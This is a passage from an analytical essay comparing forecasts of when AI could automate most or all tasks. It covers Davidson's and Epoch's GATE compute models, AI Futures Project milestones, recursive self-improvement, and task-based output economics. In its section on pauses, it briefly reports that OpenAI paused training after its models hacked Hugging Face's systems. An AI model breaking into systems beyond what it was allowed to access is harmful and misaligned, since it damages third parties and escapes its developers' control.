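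In the model, AI progress also speeds up further progress. Davidson assumes that once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of the tasks in AI research and development, investors recognise its potential and raise spending as fast as they can. The money buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. AI does a growing share of that research, which raises effective compute further and lets AI do more tasks.

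The original version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year at first. At that rate, it takes about 10 years to cross a 10,000-fold gap (log 10,000 ÷ log 2.5). At twelvefold growth a year, it takes 3.7 years.

With the original settings, AI could do 1% of cognitive tasks in about 2029, 20% in 2036 and all of them in about 2040. Going from 20% to 100% takes four years instead of ten because extra investment and research done by AI speed up the growth of effective compute. Going from 1% to 20% takes seven years, so the curve resembles the late jump, one of the three invented paths to 2035. These dates are now mainly of historical interest because effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected.

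### The 2025 update

An update of the model from early 2025 changes two inputs. One is the growth of effective compute, which it raises to about twelvefold a year based on Epoch's measurements of computing power and algorithms. This change alone moves the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

The other change is based on a guess that the best models of late 2024, with an estimated effective compute of about 10²⁷ operations, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five factors of ten, so the requirement for full automation falls from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² operations. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028.

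The forecast is not very sensitive to the guess of 2.5%. If the models of 2024 could do 1% of the tasks instead of 10%, the computing power required for all tasks would rise about 30-fold. At twelvefold growth per year, that would delay the forecast by less than a year and a half.

The author also sketches three scenarios, with an average date of 2030.

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks in 2024 | Effective compute from 1% to 100% | Growth of effective compute | Full automation |
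|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 30,000-fold | stays at its current rate | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 1,000,000-fold | slows modestly | by the end of 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 100,000,000-fold | slows sharply | about 2035 |

In the central scenario, AI can do 10% of AI research tasks at the end of 2025, 20% at the end of 2026, 50% at the end of 2027 and all of them a year later. In Davidson's model, other work is automated one to two years after AI research. The author expects robots to remain scarce even after AI can do everything in principle.

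The aggressive scenario is now very unlikely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 17 November 2026 in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. The central scenario can be tested at the end of 2027.

### How GATE calculates the share of tasks

GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI's paper, *GATE* (2025), turns effective compute *C* into a share of tasks *f* with a curve in three pieces:

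- *f* = *f*₀ while *C* is below *T*/*G*
- *f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*CG*/*T*) ÷ log *G* while *C* is between *T*/*G* and *T*
- *f* = 1 once *C* is above *T*

*T* is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, *G* is the compute gap and *f*₀ is the share of tasks that machines could do at the start. In the middle piece of the curve, every tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share of tasks AI can do by the same number of percentage points. Epoch doesn't specify which tasks are difficult, so nobody can use the curve to predict whether AI will be able to do plumbing before bookkeeping.

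By default, *f*₀ is 10% and *T* is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. Epoch sets the gap at 55% of the distance, counted in factors of ten, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to *T*. That training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the distance is 10.8 factors of ten and the gap is 5.9 of them, or nearly a millionfold. (One heading in the paper has 52%, which would make it 5.6.)

AI can also do harder tasks if it thinks for longer. *C* therefore combines the compute used for training with an allowance for the compute used to run the model:

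*C* = training compute × *ι*^(1/*m*)

Here *ι* is the largest useful increase in running compute, 100,000-fold by default. With *m* = 2, using 100 times as much compute to run the model has the same effect as using 10 times as much to train it. Extra running compute can therefore multiply *C* by at most √100,000, or about 316.

With the extra thinking, a task that needs ten times more training than the model has had takes 100 times as much computing power to run. Harder tasks also need more computing power even without extra thinking. Epoch assumes that replacing one worker takes at least 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At these minimum rates, if all the computing power that Epoch assumes is available for running AI in 2025 went into one task, it could replace about 300 million workers in a task halfway up the scale but only 10,000 in the hardest one.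 AI may therefore be able to do the hardest tasks long before it can do them on a large scale at an affordable price.

### Who invests, and where people work

Epoch leaves investment to an imaginary planner who runs the world economy and, in the default version, knows exactly how automation will proceed. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides effective compute between training better models and running existing ones. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible over all future years:

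∫ e^(−(*β* − *g*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *η*) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), *g* is population growth (0.25%) and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value (1.45). The planner gives up consumption now if faster automation will increase it enough later.

Research has strongly diminishing returns in the model. With the default settings, doubling the research budget for chips or algorithms makes them improve only about 10% faster. Chips also become more expensive when the planner buys many at once. A better chip design helps only newly installed chips, while a better algorithm also helps those already in use. In *GATE review*, Golub praises Epoch for making this distinction.

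AI in GATE contributes to research only by raising output, some of which the planner spends on research. In Davidson's model, AI does research itself. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, disagrees with some of the modelling choices and points out that GATE sets no compute aside for AI research experiments. Leaving out research by AI probably makes progress in GATE too slow, while leaving out compute for experiments makes it too fast.

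Epoch offers two extreme assumptions about workers. By default, people move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do. When AI can do 90% of tasks, each remaining task gains nine workers for every one it had at the start, because the people who did the other 90% now work on the last 10%. Under the alternative, nobody can change tasks, so the remaining tasks get no extra workers and hold back output more. Real workers would presumably fall in between, since many can retrain but retraining takes time. Epoch expects the choice to make only a modest difference to the path of output.

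### When GATE passes most tasks and all tasks

The default settings imply how much effective compute AI needs for each share of tasks. For the start of 2025, the largest training run plus the allowance for longer thinking gives an effective compute of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. The table shows when AI would reach each share if effective compute grew at a constant rate from that level.

| Share of tasks | Effective compute needed | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At twelvefold growth a year |
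|---|---|---|---|
| starts to rise above 10% | 4 × 10³⁰ | late 2030 | early 2027 |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10³³ | mid-2037 | mid-2029 |
| 90% | 7 × 10³⁵ | early 2044 | early 2032 |
| 100% | 3 × 10³⁶ | late 2045 | late 2032 |

At the faster rate, AI can do half of all tasks about three years before it can do all of them, and at the slower rate, about eight years before. The slower dates fit what Epoch AI said when it announced *GATE* (2025), that even under conservative assumptions the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports that full automation also comes within 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario of a related model by Korinek and Suh.

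In GATE, the growth rate depends on the planner, who invests on a scale that no company or government has approached. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US output in early 2026.

With so much investment, the world economy in the default run grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, so automation in the default run probably reaches about 30% of tasks in 2027. Effective compute would have to grow about 17-fold a year to reach that share by the end of 2027. At that rate, AI would be able to do half of all tasks in early 2029 and all of them in late 2031.

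The twelvefold column seems more useful, because it extends a measured trend and doesn't require the planner to spend trillions. But part of that trend comes from companies spending about 2.5 times as much on training each year as the year before, which they can't do for very long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue to 2030. The date for half of all tasks falls within that period and the date for all tasks falls after it, so a slowdown from 2030 wouldn't change the first date but could delay the second by years.

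In GATE, output growth passes 30% a year long before full automation, when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version in which investors receive only part of the benefit that research brings to society, workers can't change tasks, and investors are unsure how far automation will go. When AI has automated 40% of tasks in this version, growth reaches 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century.

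In the cautious version, investors think it equally likely that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and that it will reach 100%. The two curves are identical up to 30%, so investors can't tell from progress before that point which one they are on. Similarly, someone who extrapolates the early part of a real automation curve can't tell from it whether automation will stop partway.

All these figures follow from the assumptions, and Epoch AI warns that they are not its forecasts. It also warns that some settings cause calculation errors, and advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

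### Same end date, different gaps

The compute gap can move the date when AI can do most tasks by years without moving the date when it can do all of them. The table below uses GATE's curve and starting point but sets a constant growth rate of about 6.8-fold a year, so that AI can do all tasks at the start of 2035. The gap is the only input that differs between rows. The last three gaps are the low end, the default and the high end of Epoch's range. The last column gives the area under the curve, as for the three invented paths to 2035.

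| Compute gap | Share at the start of 2030 | Passes 50% | Passes 90% | Years of full automation, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10% | spring 2034 | late 2034 | 1.4 |
| 20,000-fold | 14% | early 2032 | mid-2034 | 3.2 |
| 900,000-fold | 37% | start of 2031 | early 2034 | 4.1 |
| 400,000,000-fold | 57% | early 2029 | late 2033 | 5.5 |

Across Epoch's range, the date when AI could do most tasks moves by almost three years, and the share of tasks automated in 2030 varies from about one in seven to more than half. The effect would be somewhat different in the full model. Early automation there raises output and therefore investment, so a wide gap would probably also bring forward the date when AI could do all tasks.

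A wider gap brings forward the date when AI can do most tasks here only because the compute needed for all tasks is fixed, so the easier tasks need less. The 2025 update instead fixes the share of tasks that today's AI can do, so a wider gap delays both dates. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks today, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. With a 10,000-fold gap, AI can do half of all tasks in 1.4 years and all of them in 3.7 years. With a millionfold gap, it takes 2.1 and 5.6 years.

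Fixing the lower end seems more sensible, because we can test what AI does today. Epoch's range for the effective compute needed for all tasks runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a span of more than seven years of progress at twelvefold annual growth. If we start from the present, evidence for a wide gap mainly suggests that the last tasks will take longer.

### How wide the gap might be

Epoch says it has only weak evidence for its default gap, and the derivation is fragile. It starts from research suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work over the next decade. Epoch assumes that compute grows 100,000-fold in a decade, so automation starts to rise at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. The gap is the distance between that level and the compute required to automate all tasks.

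Growth of five factors of ten in a decade is only about threefold a year, and this figure seems to leave out better algorithms. At twelvefold growth a year, a decade covers 10.8 factors of ten, the entire distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to full automation, so the same reasoning would leave no gap.

The ends of Epoch's range are also guesses. For the low end, Epoch supposes that two factors of ten more computing power could take AI from automating almost nothing to automating half the economy, and doubles that to four factors of ten to cover the other half. For the high end, it supposes that automation begins to rise after only two more factors of ten.

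As a rough check, METR's test results put visual computer use about three years behind programming. If compute were the only reason for the delay, three years of twelvefold annual growth would mean that computer use requires about 1,700 times as much effective compute as programming. Both are desk work, so a gap in compute requirements of less than a thousandfold across all cognitive tasks looks implausible.

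The Remote Labor Index points to a wider gap. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% between October 2025 and July 2026. If effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, it grew about 6.4-fold in those nine months. If each tenfold increase added the same number of percentage points, going from 0% to 100% would take about six tenfold increases, close to Epoch's default. Better tools explain some of the rise, so the gain from compute alone was smaller and the true gap could be wider. But scores often rise faster in the middle of a test's range than near zero, which would make the gap narrower.

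Neither calculation includes work that these tests leave out, such as dealing with clients or repairing a boiler. A gap of a thousandfold to a millionfold seems reasonable for most digital work, but there is almost no evidence for estimating the gap for the last few per cent of tasks.

### Whether the last tasks need more compute

These models assume that AI will be able to do any task once developers have enough effective compute. But a larger training run can't give an agent access to a firm's systems or the legal authority to sign a document. Where those are the obstacles, the date of automation depends on what firms and legislators do.

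Epoch acknowledges several of GATE's gaps. The model doesn't distinguish between manual and mental work, and its software replaces people at every task without needing robots. It also omits new kinds of work that people might take up as AI spreads, and data, which may be the main constraint on tasks that AI can learn only through physical experiments.

Defenders of these models usually point to the history of AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that, over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Research on scaling has since found that simple functions of computing power predict the performance of AI models well. Davidson also argues that, even if "percentage of cognitive tasks" is a poor match for reality, he knows of no better way to describe steady progress from today's AI to AI that can do everything.

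That defence is convincing for tasks AI already does to some extent, but weaker for tasks that require a new way of learning. Discovering one would count as better software and so as more effective compute, but nobody can say beforehand how many factors of ten it would add. Better algorithms also don't always multiply effective compute by a fixed factor. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones.

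Physical limits could also stop the growth of compute before AI can do everything. The GATE paper cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical operations. In GATE, full automation takes a training run of about 10³⁴ effective operations, even if the AI thinks for as long as is useful. Software can improve at most 10,000-fold under GATE's default settings, so the run needs at least 10³⁰ physical operations, near the top of that range. Automating half of all tasks would take about 5 × 10²⁸ physical operations if software had improved only a hundredfold by then. The limit therefore threatens the date for all tasks much more than the date for most tasks.

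## Whether AI research done by AI would steepen the curve

The dates in compute-based models depend on how fast effective compute grows, and AI could raise that rate by doing AI research. AI companies have good reasons to automate this research before most other work. It happens on computers, they can check many of the results automatically, and they benefit directly from each improvement. If they succeed early, AI might be able to do only a small share of human tasks for years and then learn the rest in quick succession. The automation curve would then look like the late jump, with the most-tasks and all-tasks dates close together.

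Davidson roughly estimated the effect in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. He guessed that better software had driven about half of recent AI progress, and that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could do all AI research. If half of progress speeds up tenfold and the other half doesn't change, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). On GATE's default curve, AI takes about three years to go from doing half of all tasks to doing all of them. That would fall to less than seven months if AI could do all AI research by the start of that period. Davidson also warned that bottlenecks, such as diminishing returns to research, might prevent the speed-up.

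### From automated coder to top expert

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models this sequence in stages. AI first automates coding and then research taste, the judgement needed to choose promising experiments. The group forecasts three milestones:

- Automated coder (AC): an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it.
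- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI is far better than the best experts.

AC concerns one kind of work at a few companies, so AI could reach it while most other work is still out of reach. TED-AI is close to a milestone for all cognitive tasks. If the curve has a late jump, it should fall mostly between AC and TED-AI.

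In its summer 2026 update, AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The second extends the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. The third uses the leading developer's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

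They trust uplift most. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a constant interval:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in spring 2028 when counted from summer 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

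| Assumption | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC, from the full model | 25 |
| Uplift of only 1.04 now, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |

If the uplift AI gives programmers keeps growing exponentially, AC arrives by spring 2030 even if AI hardly helps them today. The forecast therefore depends much more on that trend than on how useful AI already is.

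In spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in the summer update. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives AC a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gives 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he considers overconfident.

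Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three methods lead to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs for all three partly by judgement and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. As a separate check, the group compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress, and estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

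The interval from AC to TED-AI is much harder to estimate. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so Halstead caps the interval at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, each with equal probability. This assumption alone gives at least a 25% chance that TED-AI follows within two years of AC, 50% within five and 75% within ten. In a quarter of his simulations, he also sets a minimum of six months to allow for delays the model may have missed. The newest version of the model includes the time needed to retrain models with each new algorithm, which makes very short intervals less likely. The group's forecasts therefore allow for TED-AI arriving either soon after AC or several years later.

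### When acceleration sustains itself

AI could do all AI research without progress accelerating for long. Suppose a new tool makes research 10% faster. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again by *r* times the first gain, and so on:

total gain = 10% × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …)

If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. If *r* is 1, every round adds another 10%. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) expresses this condition in terms of AI agents: without human help, each generation must improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it.

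Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI development meets this condition. In their model, *r* is the product of three factors:

*r* = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

They measure the return to research, *r*, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both seem to grow about threefold a year, so *r* is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. Data from Epoch AI suggest that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. For *r* to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must therefore add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about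 15%.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes *r* about 0.56. Feedback of that strength would more than double the effect of any initial speed-up, but the acceleration would die out.

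This conclusion could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. The table shows *r* for different values of these two inputs, assuming research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Software efficiency grows threefold a year | Software efficiency grows tenfold a year |
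|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.2 |

Acceleration becomes self-sustaining only when the two higher inputs are combined. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But an average over 16 points probably understates the gain from the latest few, because newer models help researchers more than older ones did. Two of the paper's co-authors write in a note for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

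Even if *r* rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was. Making that step free would lower the total only to 50%, so progress stalls until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to be good at improving prompts and the software around a model, because trying out ideas there is cheap. They expect slower gains in pre-training, the long first phase of training, because testing whether an idea works at scale is expensive. A temporary rise in *r* above 1 would steepen the automation curve for a while, and progress would then slow.

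### How much AI research AI already does

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0, where it adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Anthropic applied this scale to its own research, using Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

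If the log-odds of this share kept rising at the same rate, Claude would lead half of the work by October 2026 and 90% by early 2027. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, so outsiders can see whether this happens, but the company is grading itself on a subjective scale. Epoch AI also points out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off explosive progress. Claude could be leading the easiest quarter of the work while people still do all the tasks that limit its pace.

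Anthropic's research has sped up much less than you might expect from the index. In its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company says that AI makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The table compares this with other estimates.

| Measure | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
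| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Estimate by Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | about 4-fold | AI Futures Project |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | 1.4- to 2-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all labour in AI research | 1.7-fold | AI Futures Project |
| METR's study of developers | 1.04- to 1.2-fold | AI Futures Project |
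| Anthropic's research as a whole, August 2026 | less than 2-fold | Benzinga |

The largest figures are counts of code or come from Anthropic's own staff. METR thought an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. Large gains in coding can also bring only modest gains in research. If programming took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to zero, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The Decoder reports that human code review is the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

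We'd expect the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's models since October 2025 if AI were speeding up research, but more computing power or better training data would also produce it. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew slowly, which is evidence against such a speed-up, because the horizon should grow faster and faster if each advance at OpenAI were already speeding up the next. But the agents' success rate on tasks of a few hours at least doubled between March and October, so Naam's result is stronger evidence against runaway progress than against a useful speed-up.

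AI seems to be weakest at choosing and judging research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Vincent (2026), in *Autonomous AI research is still far away*, attributes such failures to weak creative problem-solving and poor judgement. Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, but AI has done much better at replication. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it went from reproducing about 20% of published results on one benchmark in 2024 to near-perfect scores 15 months later.

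Some evidence suggests AI's judgement is improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But those results come from tasks with checkable answers, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. AI may therefore take over the measurable parts of AI research well before it can set the direction.

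### How likely forecasters think a threefold speed-up is

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast, so that in some two-year period before 2029 it grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. GATE's curve goes from half of all tasks to all of them in three years, and tripling the current pace would shorten that to one year.

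If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple in time would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5%. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human AI researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

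The pilot was small, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. It also predates the rapid rise in Anthropic's index, so the same people might now give higher probabilities. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with the pilot, because an AI that can build its successor might not do it any faster than a human team would.

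### Whether the gains would reach other work

Better AI research would steepen the automation curve only if the resulting AI could also do jobs outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, so AI might progress rapidly in mathematics, games and software, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at messier work.

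*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. A more efficient learning method wouldn't help where the data don't exist. Simulations wouldn't help either, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at work they don't yet understand.

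Cunningham and colleagues see a possible way round this. A system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to make AI learn from very few examples while it is in use. Such an AI could learn a job as a new employee does, by doing it badly at first. But employers would have to give it the work before it was good at it, so its capability would depend partly on adoption. A firm might accept that for bookkeeping, where mistakes are easy to correct, but would be unlikely to accept it for surgery.

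If the essay is right, automated AI research would make the curve jump for digital work with checkable results and then flatten. AI might be able to do most human tasks much sooner, depending on how much human work is of this kind, but the date when it could do all of them would move far less. The gap between the two dates would therefore widen, which is the opposite of what the original argument predicts.

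### Limits on compute, and pauses

Computing power probably can't keep growing at its current rate for long after 2030. US spending on AI infrastructure was 1.4% of output in early 2026. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 55% by early 2030, so growth has to slow by around then.

Suppose physical compute stops growing at the start of 2030 but software efficiency still triples every year. On GATE's default curve, AI can still do half of all tasks in mid-2029, but the date for all tasks moves from late 2032 to about the start of 2036. To keep the late-2032 date, AI would have to speed up software research enough for efficiency to grow twelvefold a year.

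Better software may not be able to make up for missing chips, however. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have mostly helped large models, so that their benefits depend on further growth in compute. They illustrate an extreme case with this formula, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

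Research also needs chips for experiments, which took up about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A million automated researchers would have to share those chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

Political decisions could slow progress too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies have also paused training for safety reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August 2026 that the pause lasted two weeks. The Associated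 Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A two-week pause delays the rest of the curve by only about two weeks, but a lasting slowdown would stretch it. If governments or companies halved the rate of progress once AI could do half of all tasks, the remaining half would take six years on GATE's curve instead of three. AI Futures Project's dates leave out this possibility because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, while President Trump rejected new rules. If more capable agents cause more serious incidents, pauses and restrictions will probably become most common when automated research would otherwise make the curve steepest.

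## Why the path matters for output and wages

The output lost to a pause in AI progress, or gained from a jump, depends on how much AI adds to output at each point on the automation curve. Economists usually study this with task-based models, in which production consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In these models, output doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks that AI does. If tasks can't replace one another, automating the first half of them only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten.

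### How the remaining tasks limit output

Suppose rewiring a house takes an electrician ten days, one for each of ten tasks. If AI does five of the tasks at negligible cost, the electrician needs five days per house, and if AI does nine, only one. Each task AI takes over saves one day, but the later savings raise output much more. Going from ten days to nine raises it by 11%, and going from two days to one doubles it.

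Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a standard formula to combine tasks into total output. With equally important tasks, it is:

*Y* = (∫ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) d*i*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount done of task *i*, and the integral runs over all tasks, which together count as 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is close to 0, more of one task hardly makes up for less of another, and output is close to the amount of the scarcest task. When *σ* is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task would make output unlimited. But no number of price quotations can rewire a house, so Jones and Tonetti assume that *σ* is below 1. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links", and other economists call them "bottlenecks".

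The effect of automation follows from three assumptions:

- Before automation, *L* workers spread evenly over all tasks do an amount *L* of each, so output is *L*.
- AI then does a share *β* of the tasks in unlimited amounts. The exponent (*σ*−1)/*σ* is negative, so these tasks add nothing to the integral and no longer limit output.
- The workers move to the other tasks and do an amount *L*/(1−*β*) of each.

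Putting these amounts into the formula gives

output = *L* × (1/(1−*β*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

If the workers can't move, people still do only an amount *L* of each remaining task, and the outer exponent becomes *σ*/(1−*σ*). The table shows the ratio of new output to old in each case.

| Share automated | Workers move, *σ* near 0 | Workers move, *σ* = 0.3 | Workers move, *σ* = 0.5 | Nobody moves, *σ* near 0 | Nobody moves, *σ* = 0.3 | Nobody moves, *σ* = 0.5 |
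|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |

These figures are ceilings because they assume that every firm uses AI for every task it can do, that the AI costs nothing to run, and that a bookkeeper who switches to wiring is immediately as good as an electrician. If AI could do 77% of tasks but firms had automated only a quarter of those, the ceiling with *σ* near 0 would fall from 4.3 to about 1.2. The formula also leaves out new technology, so output could rise further if AI made people better at their remaining tasks or invented better materials.

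Jones and Tonetti apply the version without movement to two extreme cases. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so with *σ* = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. With *σ* = 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, would raise it by less than 20%.

The second result looks implausibly small, partly because former cognitive workers produce nothing else in that calculation. If they all moved to physical tasks and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Even then, the existing stock of buildings and machines, which earns the remaining third of income, would limit output.

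### The three invented paths

The table gives rough ceilings on output along the three invented paths to 2035, assuming that workers move and that *σ* is near 0. The last row shows the version of the early rise in which AI doesn't finish learning the last tenth of tasks until 2045.

| Path | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 2.0 | 4.3 | 20 |
| Straight line | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
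| Late jump | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Early rise, last tasks in 2045 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 12 |

AI can do every human task in 2035 on both paths, but in 2030 the ceiling is more than three times as high on the early rise as on the late jump.

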